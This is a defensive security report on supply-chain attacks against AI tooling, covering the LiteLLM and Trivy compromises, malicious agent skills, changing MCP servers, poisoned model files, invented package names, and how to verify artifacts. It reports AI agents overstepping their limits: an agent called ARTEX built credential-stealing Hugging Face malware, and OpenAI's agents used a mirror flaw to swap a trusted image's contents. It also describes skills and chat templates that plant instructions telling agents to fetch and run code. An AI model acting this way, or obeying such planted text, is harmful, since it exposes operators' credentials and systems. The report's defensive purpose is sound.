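| LiteLLM 1.107.0 images | 21 October, 11:46–14:20 | 2 h 34 min | *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* |

In October, LiteLLM's staff took almost an hour longer to remove the images than the PyPI package because, according to Jensen and Wang, they first had to wake the colleagues who had access to the Docker registry. For Trivy, Docker gives a window that ends at 01:36 on 23 March but says the images were removed at around 08:00, so a cautious search would run to the later time.

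The number of infected builds a company finds depends on the window it searches. Suppose a company runs 1,200 builds a day, evenly spread at 50 an hour, and each installs the newest LiteLLM. A 40-minute window catches about 33 builds and a 152-minute window about 127. If half the builds pin LiteLLM to an older version, the numbers fall to about 17 and 63. Searching only the shorter window would miss 94 infected builds in the first case and 46 in the second. Extending the search to 16:00 means checking about 268 builds, which a script can do in minutes. Real builds cluster in working hours, so a company should count its own rather than rely on an average.

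### How many installations took the newest version

*Pinning* a dependency means fixing it to one version, so that the installer ignores newer ones. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version each time, which is close to the assumption that half the builds are pinned.

PyPI reached this estimate by comparing two rates. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, which PyPI averages to about 1,700 a minute. Dividing the 780 malicious downloads a minute by 1,700 gives 46%, and using the two ends of the weekly range gives 39% and 53%. The arithmetic holds, but the result depends on the normal rate. Snyk puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day, or 2,360 a minute, which would lower the unpinned share to a third. The attack also happened on a Tuesday, during working hours in Europe, when the rate may well differ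 from the weekly average. The estimate also counts installations rather than users, so a company that rebuilds its software every few minutes affects it far more than one that rebuilds once a month.

FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency (88%) had version rules that allowed the malicious releases. Most set only a minimum version. Package authors wrote these rules, so a user with a lock file could still have been safe. But someone who installed one of the 2,054 packages afresh during the attack would have received the malware without requesting LiteLLM directly.

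### Searching for the package

Build logs are a good place to start, since they usually list every package a job installed, including indirect dependencies. LiteLLM published two scripts, written by a community member, that search a company's GitHub or GitLab logs for the malicious versions. The scripts' default date and time window both need changing. The default window covers jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC, which misses the last 27 minutes before the quarantine, or more than 20 builds in the example above. The scripts also skip any job whose log they can't retrieve, so an empty result may only mean that the logs have expired.

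Lock files can rule out many systems at once. If a project's lock file dates from before the attack and nobody regenerated it during the window, builds that installed from it didn't take the malicious version. Searching the file's history as well as its current state would show whether someone updated it on the morning of 24 March and changed it back the next day. PyPI warns that a list of versions made with pip freeze is not a lock file, because it contains no digests.

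Tools that install their own dependencies are easier to overlook. The plugin in a FutureSearch engineer's editor fetched its dependencies when it started, so a search of only the lock files for the company's products could easily have missed it. LiteLLM lists agent frameworks and MCP servers among the tools likely to bring in the compromised package. Developers' laptops therefore need the same search as build machines.

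Copies also remain after a registry removes the original. Installers such as pip and uv keep downloaded files in a cache on each machine, and many companies run a *mirror*, their own copy of a registry, so that builds continue when the public one is down. Either can supply the malicious version days later. The company's exposure window lasts until someone has cleared both.

Container images also preserve the package. An image built at noon on 24 March may have sat unused for a month and then started on hundreds of machines. The search should cover every image built in the window and every later image based on one of them. The official LiteLLM image was safe in March because the company had pinned its dependencies. In October the official images were malicious, and people could get them by pulling the "latest" or "main-stable" tag.

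A file called litellm_init.pth among a machine's Python packages is strong evidence of an infection. So is an unexpected public repository named tpcp-docs in the company's GitHub account, because the malware in Trivy created one to hold stolen data when it couldn't reach the attackers' server. The absence of such traces is much weaker evidence that a machine is clean, since version 1.82.7, for instance, had no .pth file. Datadog recommends separating machines that only had the package from those that probably ran it, and treating a machine as safe only if there is proof that the malware never ran.

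### Replacing what the malware could read

Every credential an affected machine could reach should be treated as stolen, including those in its files and settings and those it could have fetched from elsewhere, such as a central password store. Datadog advises dealing first with credentials that let someone publish code, enter build pipelines, read shared secrets or create new machines, since an attacker can use these to reach other systems. If the machine had any part in releasing software, the company should also review what it has released since the compromise.

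Aqua Security and LiteLLM each failed to revoke some credentials, and each failure enabled an attack. A list of credentials with the date each was revoked would have shown which ones LiteLLM had missed. All the old credentials have to be revoked before anyone creates new ones, or at least at the same time.

Removing a compromised package doesn't undo everything it did. The malware in the March versions of LiteLLM installed a second program that regularly requested more code from the attackers' server. On Kubernetes, the malware also tried to create a privileged pod on every node, much as the agents did at Hugging Face. After the October attack, users had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM, because installing a good version over them was not enough. Datadog therefore recommends rebuilding important systems from known-good images.

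### Pinning and waiting

Most of these infections happened because a machine installed a new version within hours of its release. A team can avoid this by pinning its dependencies and deciding itself when to update, or by setting its installer to ignore any version younger than, say, three days. PyPI recommends both. The installer uv already supported such a waiting period at the time of the March attacks, and PyPI expected pip to add one in April.

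A three-day wait would have kept out every malicious PyPI version in the table, since none stayed available for four hours. The wait works less well if everyone adopts it, because early installs can expose malware. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware when one of its machines installed the package within minutes and crashed. PyPI hopes that researchers who scan new releases will use the extra time to find malware. The Telnyx case offers some support for this, since reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine. But that quarantine took 3 hours and 42 minutes, and malware that does nothing noticeable for a week would outlast the wait.

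Pinning a dependency is reliable only if the pinned reference can't be changed. Projects that had pinned trivy-action to a version tag still received the malicious code, because the attackers moved the tags. Waiting a few days might not have helped either, since the attackers had copied the old dates. Aqua Security now advises pinning such steps to the full fingerprint of the code, which can't be redirected to different code. For Python packages, a lock file with digests gives the same protection, but only for the team's own builds. If the team publishes a library whose version rules allow any newer LiteLLM, the library's users can still receive a malicious release.

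Both measures also delay repairs. In April LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in how its gateway checks keys, which under certain conditions gave outsiders access to the database. According to Penligent, the flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. That range includes 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had told people to return to in March and had since checked for malware and listed as clean. A user who pinned 1.82.6 and never updated it was safe from TeamPCP but had a vulnerable gateway. The security company Sysdig saw targeted attempts to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after the warning had spread. If a fix and a warning appear together, a user who waits three days to install the fix remains exposed for about 36 hours after such attempts begin.

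The sensible compromise is to wait by default and make an exception for security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used services that propose updates, already skip the waiting period for these. The exception should depend on a warning from someone outside the project, because an attacker who controls a project, as the one in October did, can call any release an urgent fix. Even a one-day delay is hard to justify for a flaw that outsiders can exploit over the internet, while an update that only adds features can wait a week with almost no downside.

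Even updating immediately may be too slow for the most severe flaws. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can read a public fix and work out the flaw before most users have updated. In October it announced a private registry that will offer fixes for the most severe flaws before those fixes are public. Users without access to the registry will get each fix at the same time as attackers.

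## Checking agent tools and model files before they are used

Text alone can misdirect an AI agent, whereas the malicious LiteLLM versions did nothing until a computer ran their code. The model behind an agent receives the user's request, the instructions of any skill it has loaded, the descriptions of its tools and the results of its last action as one long text. Developers mark the source of each part and train models to give the user's words more weight, but a model may still follow an instruction from another source.

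Suppose the team whose agent looks up and changes customers' orders adds a skill for refunds. The skill instructs the agent to install a helper package first. The agent installs it on a machine that holds the team's credentials, then reports that the refund went through. Nobody on the team chose the package or read the instruction to install it. Something similar happened at FutureSearch in March, when a plugin fetched the infected LiteLLM on its own, without any malicious instruction.

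### Skills

The core of a skill is a text file called SKILL.md, written for the agent to read. To install a skill, a user copies its folder to a place where the agent looks. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the skill then works with the files, network access and credentials the agent already has. A skill's author can list the tools it uses. In at least one major agent, this list lets the agent use those tools without asking first but doesn't block any others, even though it resembles a phone app's permission request.

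Attackers soon exploited this on ClawHub, the main registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and reported 341 malicious skills on 1 February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February another security company, Antiy, had attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts. Once installed, the skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to pay for AI models.

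The two totals differ partly because Antiy extended Koi Security's search, and probably also because the companies counted differently. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) gives a third figure, 76, for skills its researchers confirmed by hand in an older copy of ClawHub. They counted a skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name or account, and they didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. All such totals count uploads, not installations, so one attacker with a script can raise them by hundreds in a day.

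Publishing on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. The registry didn't verify anyone's identity, so nothing distinguished the twelve accounts from those of honest newcomers. An attacker who lost an account could register another and wait a week.

The most careful count of malicious skills covers two other registries. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and used text patterns and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each of these in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake keys as bait. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key out of the container. Two researchers reviewed them independently and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries later removed all 157.

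Of the weaknesses the researchers labeled in these skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in scripts, so a scanner that reads only code would have missed most of them.

Their method rarely raises a false alarm. In a test on 300 labeled skills, 99.6% of those it flagged as malicious were. It misses attacks more often. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 78 more malicious skills, about half the number confirmed. The greater uncertainty is that 93.2% of the 413 contained triggers that nothing set off within the 60 seconds, so the test couldn't show what these skills would do later.

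Other published rates are much higher, mainly because they count different things.

| Who judged the skills | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's scanners | Flagged as suspicious | 46.8% |
| Scanners on Skills.sh | Flagged as suspicious | 23.0% |
| SkillsDirectory's scanner | Flagged as suspicious | 6.0% |
| An earlier study of 31,132 skills | Any security weakness, including honest mistakes | 26.1% |
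| Pandey and colleagues, 6,309 skills | An AI model's verdict of suspicious or malicious | About 5% |
| Liu and colleagues, 98,380 skills | Malicious behaviour confirmed by two people | 0.16% |

The earlier study, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), left out 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed. Malicious skills are more likely than others to disappear, so a count based on the remaining skills probably misses some malicious ones.

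The marketplaces' figures come from *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), which also tested whether so many alarms could be right. Where a flagged skill belonged to a project on GitHub, the researchers checked whether the rest of the project explained its behaviour. For example, a skill that reads every file in a folder looks less alarming inside a backup program. Of 2,887 flagged combinations of skill and project, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is good evidence that scanners raise far too many alarms, but weaker evidence that the other 2,872 are safe, because an attacker can write a project that appears to explain a malicious skill's behaviour.

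A harmless skill can also become dangerous if someone else takes control of it. Some marketplaces link to skills on GitHub rather than hosting them. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that an outsider could have taken over. These contained 121 listed skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installations.

A skill's capabilities therefore matter even when its author is honest. Pandey and colleagues found signs that half the skills in their sample can run system commands and that 13% can access credentials. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable settings listed any tools, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do, rising to 88% on ClawHub. The sample covers moderately popular skills, and an AI model judged them. To check for missed threats, people read in full 140 of the skills rated harmless and found no threats. This implies with 95% confidence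 that less than about 2.1% of the skills rated harmless are threats. The researchers give no matching figure for false alarms.

### MCP servers

Some MCP servers run on the user's own machine. These are packages, so a lock file with digests can pin their code. Others run on their operator's machines, and the user has only a web address. When a session starts, the agent's software fetches the server's list of tools and their descriptions and passes it to the model. After the user approves the list, the operator can change the descriptions, or keep them and change what the tools do with the user's data. The agent's software can detect a changed description by comparing digests, but it can't detect new code behind an unchanged description. Approving a local file has the same limit if the file only forwards requests to a remote server.

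The best-known case of an agent tool becoming malicious is postmark-mcp, an npm package that ran as a local server and let agents send email through the Postmark service. Postmark had no part in making it. Koi Security reported in September 2025 that fifteen versions had worked as described before version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The tool still worked as described, so rereading its description would not have revealed the change. Users who had pinned an older version were safe, and researchers could find the new line by comparing the two versions. If the developer had offered the tool as a remote server, every user would have received the change at once, with no older version to keep and no code to compare.

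*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measures how often servers change. In August 2026, the public MCP registry listed 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Of those 8,900, 40.6% had changed their description or destination at least once while every identifier stayed the same, and 370 had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The true rate of change is higher because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared.

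Some servers also disappear soon after a review. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports four searches of the open internet for MCP servers in July 2026. The number of servers confirmed as active fell by 41.6% between the last two searches, which were 72 hours apart.

Scanning source code produces many false alarms and can miss hidden instructions. Kraishan ran a pattern-based scanner on 14,353 servers and checked 294 of its findings by hand, of which 56% were correct. For command injection, a flaw that lets outside input reach the system's command line, 17% were correct, which lowers the estimated share of affected servers from 1.06% to 0.18%. The scanner found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but it may have missed some because it searched for fixed patterns. The wording of such instructions varies so much that Liu and colleagues needed a language model to find them in skills. A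 remote server may also run different code from the code in its public repository.

Users don't do much better by eye. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies in which people had widespread difficulty recognising malicious servers.

### Model files

People who run language models on their own computers often download them in the GGUF format, which stores a model's weights and settings in a single file. The settings usually include a *chat template*, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template can add sentences that never appear in the chat window.

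On 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious GGUF files. By the next day people had downloaded them 2,428 times, as Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The title overstates the result by counting downloads as victims, since many people who downloaded the files may never have triggered the attack. The count later rose to 2,807, according to Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. Faisal adds that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of these was malicious.

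An account called Mir2k had published two of the five models. After the weights in each file, it had added a Windows program that steals passwords and gives an attacker control of the machine. Software that loads GGUF files doesn't read past the weights, so the models worked normally. The template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a certain command. If a user ran that command, it would unpack and start the program.

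The other three models came from the account timdedid and targeted agents. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack would work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the Mir2k models appeared on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. On 26 November, the account replaced these with templates that contained an instruction to start a malicious program already inside the files. Someone who read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. If they had also pinned that version, they would have kept a file that contained the program but no instruction to start it.

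Ordinary scanners missed these files. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, which excludes many language models. Antivirus programs did not flag the files either, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), and in one file the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that scanners look for. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick found a copy of one model still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models. The copy's digest matched that of the malicious file. Comparing digests reliably finds further copies of a file already recognised as malicious.

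Five in 3.27 million is reassuringly few, but the scan looked for particular tricks in templates and file structure, so it could not detect harmful behaviour that a model had learned in training. It also did not cover repositories that Hugging Face had already disabled, including thirteen disabled two days earlier.

An AI agent made those thirteen, according to the security company JFrog, whose findings appear in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). On 24 November the agent published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama model. The model's settings pointed to Python files that would run if the user allowed remote code, much like the old dataset loader scripts. The code collected credentials and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository, a channel OpenAI's agents had also used in July.

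The code first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the agent's own machine, and published the agent's API key and database password. This leak let JFrog identify the agent as ARTEX, which was built to attack computer systems and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Five hours after the upload, the same account published another model. It had no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

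Popularity is a poor guide to which models are safe. In May 2026 someone uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model to Hugging Face, with a description copied almost word for word and a program that fetched password-stealing malware (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fake reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, and that the attackers are suspected of inflating both numbers. Kraishan found almost no correlation between an MCP server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in its code.

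### Package names that models invent

An agent can also create an opening for an attacker by mistake. Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist but has a plausible name. If an attacker registers that name, the next agent to make the same mistake installs the attacker's code.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) analyzed 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models and compared the packages the models recommended with lists of real ones. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each, 43% of the names came back every time. An attacker can therefore find names worth registering by asking a model the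 same questions its users ask. The models in the study are now old, and current agents can look a name up before installing it, so today's rates are probably lower.

An earlier experiment showed that such names attract real installations. The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli. No package existed under that name, so Lanyado uploaded an empty one to PyPI. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

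Checking that a package exists protects a user only until an attacker registers the name. Pandey and colleagues included this check in their scan of skills, but they point out that a real package may still be the wrong one. A waiting period for new versions doesn't help much, since an attacker can register a name months before anyone asks for it. It is safer to let the agent install only packages from a team-approved list, and to have a person add new packages after finding their names in the documentation of the projects that make them.

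### Carrying out the check

A check should begin with the source. KIberblick advises reaching a model through the link on its maker's own website, because anyone can put a well-known name in a repository's title. The same applies to skills and MCP servers.

Someone then has to read everything the agent will read. For a skill, the reviewer reads the whole folder as plain text, including comments and invisible characters, which a formatted page may hide. For an MCP server, the reviewer reads the tool descriptions as the model receives them. For a model, the reviewer reads the chat template, or the team replaces it with one it has already reviewed, as ThreatRoundup suggests. Most of these texts are short enough to read in full. The reviewer should pay special attention to any instruction to fetch something else, because downloading and running outside code was the most common weakness in the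 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues studied, and reviewing a skill doesn't cover a script that the agent downloads later.

After the review, the team should pin what it has read. It can record the exact version and digest of each skill or model and give everyone that copy. For a remote MCP server, it can record only the host and a digest of the tool descriptions. If the tool will handle anything sensitive, a server the team can run itself is a better choice.

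Models should be loaded with remote code switched off, preferably from safetensors files, which hold only weights and a short description of them. The loading program rejects a safetensors file with extra data at the end. Switching off remote code is not completely reliable. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes three flaws in Hugging Face's library for image-generating models that let a malicious repository run code despite the safeguard. The library should therefore be kept up to date, and an unfamiliar model should first be loaded on a machine without credentials.

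Because any of these checks can fail, the agent's permissions matter most. The operator should set them outside the skill, in the agent's own software or the operating system, since a skill's list of tools doesn't restrict what the agent can do. The refund agent needs to look up orders and issue refunds up to a certain amount. It doesn't need to run system commands or read the team's cloud keys, and without those rights a malicious instruction to install a package would fail. A server that loads models can have permission to download from Hugging Face but not to upload, which would have stopped the ARTEX agent's code from sending out what it stole.

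Finally, a changed tool needs a new approval, which adds work for reviewers. Kraishan counted 16,627 changes among the 8,900 servers with several versions, over at most eleven months. A team using 20 such servers would see about 37 changes in that time if its servers were typical. That is less than one a week on average, but the changes come in bursts, with a median gap of one day between changed versions. The count also leaves out changes to tool definitions, which the registry doesn't record. A person who has to approve every reworded description will soon approve them all without reading, including any malicious ones.

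Kraishan recommends asking for consent again whenever a server moves to a different host. Such moves made up 441 of the 16,627 changes, so the team with 20 servers would see about one such move. New permissions and new instructions to download something also justify stopping the agent until someone has reviewed them. For other changes, the agent can keep using the pinned version while a person reviews the differences once a week. A remote server has no pinned version, so the team must either accept its changes unread or do without the tool until the review.

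## Comparing packages and container images with a trusted copy

Most people request a container image by name and tag, such as "latest" or "0.69.4". Anyone with permission to publish the image can point a tag at different contents, as the attackers did with the tags of Trivy's pipeline steps.

The attackers did the same with Trivy's images on Docker Hub. Aqua Security deleted the malicious image 0.69.4 at 22:20 UTC on 19 March 2026. Docker reports that five hours later the attackers pointed the "latest" tag at malicious contents again, and that on 22 March they uploaded 0.69.5 and 0.69.6. They used Aqua Security's credentials, so Docker Hub couldn't distinguish these uploads from ordinary ones.

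An image also has a digest, which nobody can reassign to different contents. Each layer has its own digest, and a short file called a *manifest* lists the digests of every layer and of the image's settings. The manifest's digest serves as the image's digest, so it covers every layer. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), an advisory with Aqua Security's findings, the attack did not affect people who requested Trivy's images by digest.

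Pinning doesn't cover anything that the pinned code fetches. Some projects had pinned trivy-action to the fingerprint of a version from before 9 April 2025. That version was safe, but it could fetch setup-trivy, a second step whose tags the attackers had also moved.

### How images carry a compromise further

Many images can share the same layers, which saves space, but if a base image contains a malicious package, so does every image built on it. Removing the package from its registry doesn't remove it from those images.

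The xz backdoor shows how long such a package can last. xz is a compression program whose library is part of most Linux systems. A developer using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for two years and then added a backdoor that lets the holder of a secret key into machines through SSH, the usual service for remote login. Debian and several other Linux distributions had already packaged the backdoored version when the backdoor was discovered in late March 2024.

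More than a year later, the security company Binarly found 12 Debian images on Docker Hub that still contained it. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) also lists 24 images built on these. Two of them appear, from their names, to be for build machines. In four cases, the infected tag was the newest one available.

The real number of infected images is almost certainly higher. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories and no way to look up which images use a given base image, so Binarly compiled a list of likely repositories by hand. It checked only Debian images and did not look beyond those built directly on the infected ones. The danger is limited, though, because an attacker needs both the secret key and a container that runs SSH, and most containers don't.

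Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the old images, but the maintainers left them in place. Binarly agrees with the maintainers that people should use current images. But a team that pinned one of the old images by digest would get the backdoor every time, because a digest guarantees only that the contents stay the same.

Digests help with cleanup because a shared layer has the same digest in every image that uses it. An operator can search all its images for an infected layer's digest and find the images that contain it, even under other names. The search misses images whose builders merged that layer with others.

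### Making the comparison

The operator first needs a list of everything it has published. The registry can supply one, but that list includes anything an attacker uploaded, so the operator should check it against the releases in the source repository. This check alone can expose a malicious version. Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 had no matching release on GitHub, and neither did the malicious March versions of LiteLLM.

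The operator also has to get a list of what is running from the machines themselves. A settings file that requests "latest" doesn't show which image a machine downloaded three weeks ago, but the software that runs the containers normally records the image's digest.

Next, the operator needs digests from a source the attacker couldn't alter, such as a customer's old lock file or a backup on storage that blocks changes. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, suggests copying a package's digest from its PyPI page. This protects a team from later changes if the file was good when the team copied its digest. For LiteLLM 1.82.8, the page would have shown the digest of the attackers' file.

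What a match means depends on when someone made the trusted copy and where they kept it. Suppose an attacker replaced a package on 10 May, and investigators compare the malicious file with four records.

| Trusted copy | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Digest recorded on 2 May, kept in a separate account | Mismatch | The file changed after 2 May |
| Digest recorded on 12 May, kept in a separate account | Match | The file hasn't changed since 12 May |
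| Digest recorded on 2 May, kept in the registry the attacker controlled | Match, if the attacker replaced the digest too | Nothing |
| Copy that a mirror downloaded on 11 May | Match | Both copies came from the attacker |

Only the first record exposes the attack. To choose one like it, investigators need to know when the intruder first got in, and they may find an earlier date as they learn more. In the Trivy case, the first break-in was in late February, version 0.69.3 came out after that, and the first malicious release followed on 19 March. GitHub lists 0.69.3 as safe and notes that a setting called immutable releases protected it by preventing changes after publication. But the setting would have preserved a malicious release just as well, so someone has to have examined the contents of 0.69.3 to show that it was good to begin with.

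Digests can be compared in seconds, but it can take days to explain the mismatches. Every mismatch needs an explanation because a different digest doesn't show whether the file is malicious or just a harmless rebuild. Any artifact with no trusted record also needs an explanation.

Some mismatches occur because an image for several types of processor has one digest for the whole set and another for each type. The malicious Trivy 0.69.4 image had four processor-specific digests, but Docker's notice gives only the digest for the set. Someone who searched for that digest alone could miss a machine whose records show the digest for its own processor type.

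Other mismatches happen when a colleague rebuilds an image without recording it or a tool repacks a file. To find the cause, an investigator has to unpack both copies and compare them file by file. The Mozilla.ai guide recommends comparing critical packages with their source code in this way. LiteLLM's source on GitHub was clean throughout the March attack, so anyone who compared it with the unpacked 1.82.8 package would have seen an extra .pth file. The guide says that some of its advice doesn't scale to hundreds of dependencies, and this step is probably the hardest to scale. But if an investigator dismisses a difference as "probably a rebuild" without looking, the comparison can't show that the artifact is clean.

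### Signatures and public logs

If a company has no old digests in a safe place after a breach, public signing logs can sometimes supply them. When a project signs an artifact through Sigstore, a free signing service, the signing tool normally records the artifact's digest and the time in a public log. The log's operator is supposed to only add entries, not change or remove them.

Outsiders can check that the operator keeps to this. The log's software computes a digest for each entry, then one for each pair of digests, and so on, until a single digest covers the whole log. Changing or deleting an old entry changes this top digest, which outsiders have already saved. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* digests, so 20 are enough for a million entries. Outsiders must also compare the top digests they receive with each other, because a dishonest operator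 could otherwise show different logs to different people.

Controlling a registry doesn't let an intruder sign as the project's build pipeline or backdate a signature. GitHub's advisory relies on these limits in presenting Trivy 0.69.2 as safe. It shows users how to verify that the image's signature came from Aqua Security's GitHub account, and then how to look up the signature dates in the log. All six entries for the image are from 1 March, 18 days before the malicious release. These dates rule out tampering during the attack of 19 March, but not during the break-in of late February.

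The date matters because the signer's identity may not be enough. The attackers published 0.69.4 by starting Trivy's own release pipeline, and the advisory's list of malicious images includes a signature for that version. The advisory doesn't state whether the signature is valid. If it is, a check of the identity alone would have accepted the malicious image. The attackers published 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 with stolen Docker Hub credentials, bypassing GitHub, so a check that required a signature from the project's pipeline should have rejected both.

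A project can also use a log to discover signatures in its name that it didn't make, if someone watches for them. The log doesn't show which version a user should have. An intruder could point the "latest" tag at an old release with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid.

### Internal mirrors as a shared point of trust

The Mozilla.ai guide recommends that companies download packages through an internal mirror that serves only approved versions, so they can block a bad release in one place. But every team then depends on the same system. A comment in SC Media calls such repositories "single points of trust".

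Many companies use Artifactory, a program from JFrog, for this purpose. On 27 July 2026, JFrog disclosed 13 flaws in it, after OpenAI reported some that its models had found. Several could give a user with few permissions the powers of an administrator. Another could let such a user write to restricted *metadata*, the records that describe packages and direct installers to the right files. JFrog protected its cloud customers, but companies that ran their own copies had to install the fixes themselves.

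JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), the company's statement on the July flaws, mentions no altered packages. But OpenAI later reported one case in which its agents had used another flaw, which JFrog published on 12 August, to make OpenAI's mirror store different contents under the name of a trusted container image. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had downloaded or run the replacement.

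Comparing the stored files would miss changes to their metadata. Infosecurity Magazine describes two Artifactory flaws, one from the July list and one that JFrog published in August, that let users change metadata without touching the packages. Every file in the mirror would still match its digest, but the altered metadata could make an installer download from somewhere else. After a breach, the operator therefore has to check the metadata as well, or empty the mirror and refill it from the original registries.

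Attackers can also exploit such flaws quickly. On 28 August, JFrog fixed one that could give an outsider administrator rights. By 1 September, attackers were using it to create administrator tokens and list users, according to SOC Prime's *CVE-2026-82329*.

A company can rely less on its mirror if each machine checks what it receives. If a team's lock file holds digests from the original registry, the installer will reject a substituted package regardless of the mirror's metadata. The same applies to images that a team requests by digest. The replacement at OpenAI could have reached only machines that requested the image by name. Packages that a company writes for its own use have no public original, so the company needs to record their digests outside the mirror.

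### Rebuilding from source

If the supplier's build pipeline was already compromised when it made an artifact, the registry, the mirror and every old lock file will match the same malicious file. Rebuilding the artifact from its source on separate machines can still expose anything the attacker added during the build or upload. SLSA points out that a clean rebuild would not have matched the malicious TanStack packages, even though their signatures were valid.

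The Trivy attack provides some evidence that separate builds work. Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, builds its official version of Trivy from source. GitHub's advisory lists that version as unaffected because the malicious code never reached the project's main branch. Trivy's own pipeline had downloaded it during the build.

But untampered builds often differ too. Many tools write the current time into their output, so two builds a minute apart produce different files. An archive may store files in whatever order the disk lists them. A newer compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, may produce different instructions for the same line. Builders can keep the recorded time constant with a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which many tools support. Reproducing the compiler's output requires the exact version of every build tool, and publishers often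 don't record which versions they used.

Two studies measured how often rebuilding works. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026) started with 12,180 releases of popular Python packages and excluded the 1,731 that contain compiled parts. They tried to rebuild the rest with two automatic tools, macaron and OSS Rebuild, and compared the results with the files on PyPI. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub projects with a *Dockerfile*, the list of instructions for building an image. Solarin built each image twice and compared the results.

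| What the researchers rebuilt | Build succeeded | Successful builds that matched byte for byte | Matches after dealing with harmless differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python packages, with macaron | 68.0% | 15.4% | 60.2% |
| Python packages, with OSS Rebuild | 56.5% | 19.1% | 78.9% |
| Container images | 56.1% | 2.7% | 21.3% |

Multiplying the first two columns shows that neither tool could exactly reproduce more than 11% of the Python releases it tried. The last column better shows what a patient investigator could achieve. For the packages, Dietrich and colleagues used a program that applies fixed rules to remove differences known to be harmless, and they counted only rebuilds that used the same source as the original. An attacker could hide a change in anything those rules ignore. For the images, Solarin set fixed dates before building and still required identical bytes.

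Many attempts failed before there was anything to compare. For 1,400 releases, macaron couldn't find the source repository. OSS Rebuild didn't support the way LiteLLM 1.83.13 was built, and macaron couldn't get a build tool that a test version of LiteLLM 1.84.0 needed. Neither tool tries to rebuild packages with compiled parts, such as the machine-learning framework PyTorch, and AI platforms depend heavily on these packages.

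Builders who control their tools can reproduce far more packages. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found that 98.28% of Python packages in Nix, a package manager that fixes every input to a build, were reproducible in April 2023, up from 27.64% in December 2017. Another study, summarised in *SoK* (2025), raised the share of Python packages that could be reproduced from 12.2% to 98%, mainly by making pip set the same file permissions every time. The low rates on PyPI seem to reflect how people publish packages more than any limit of Python.

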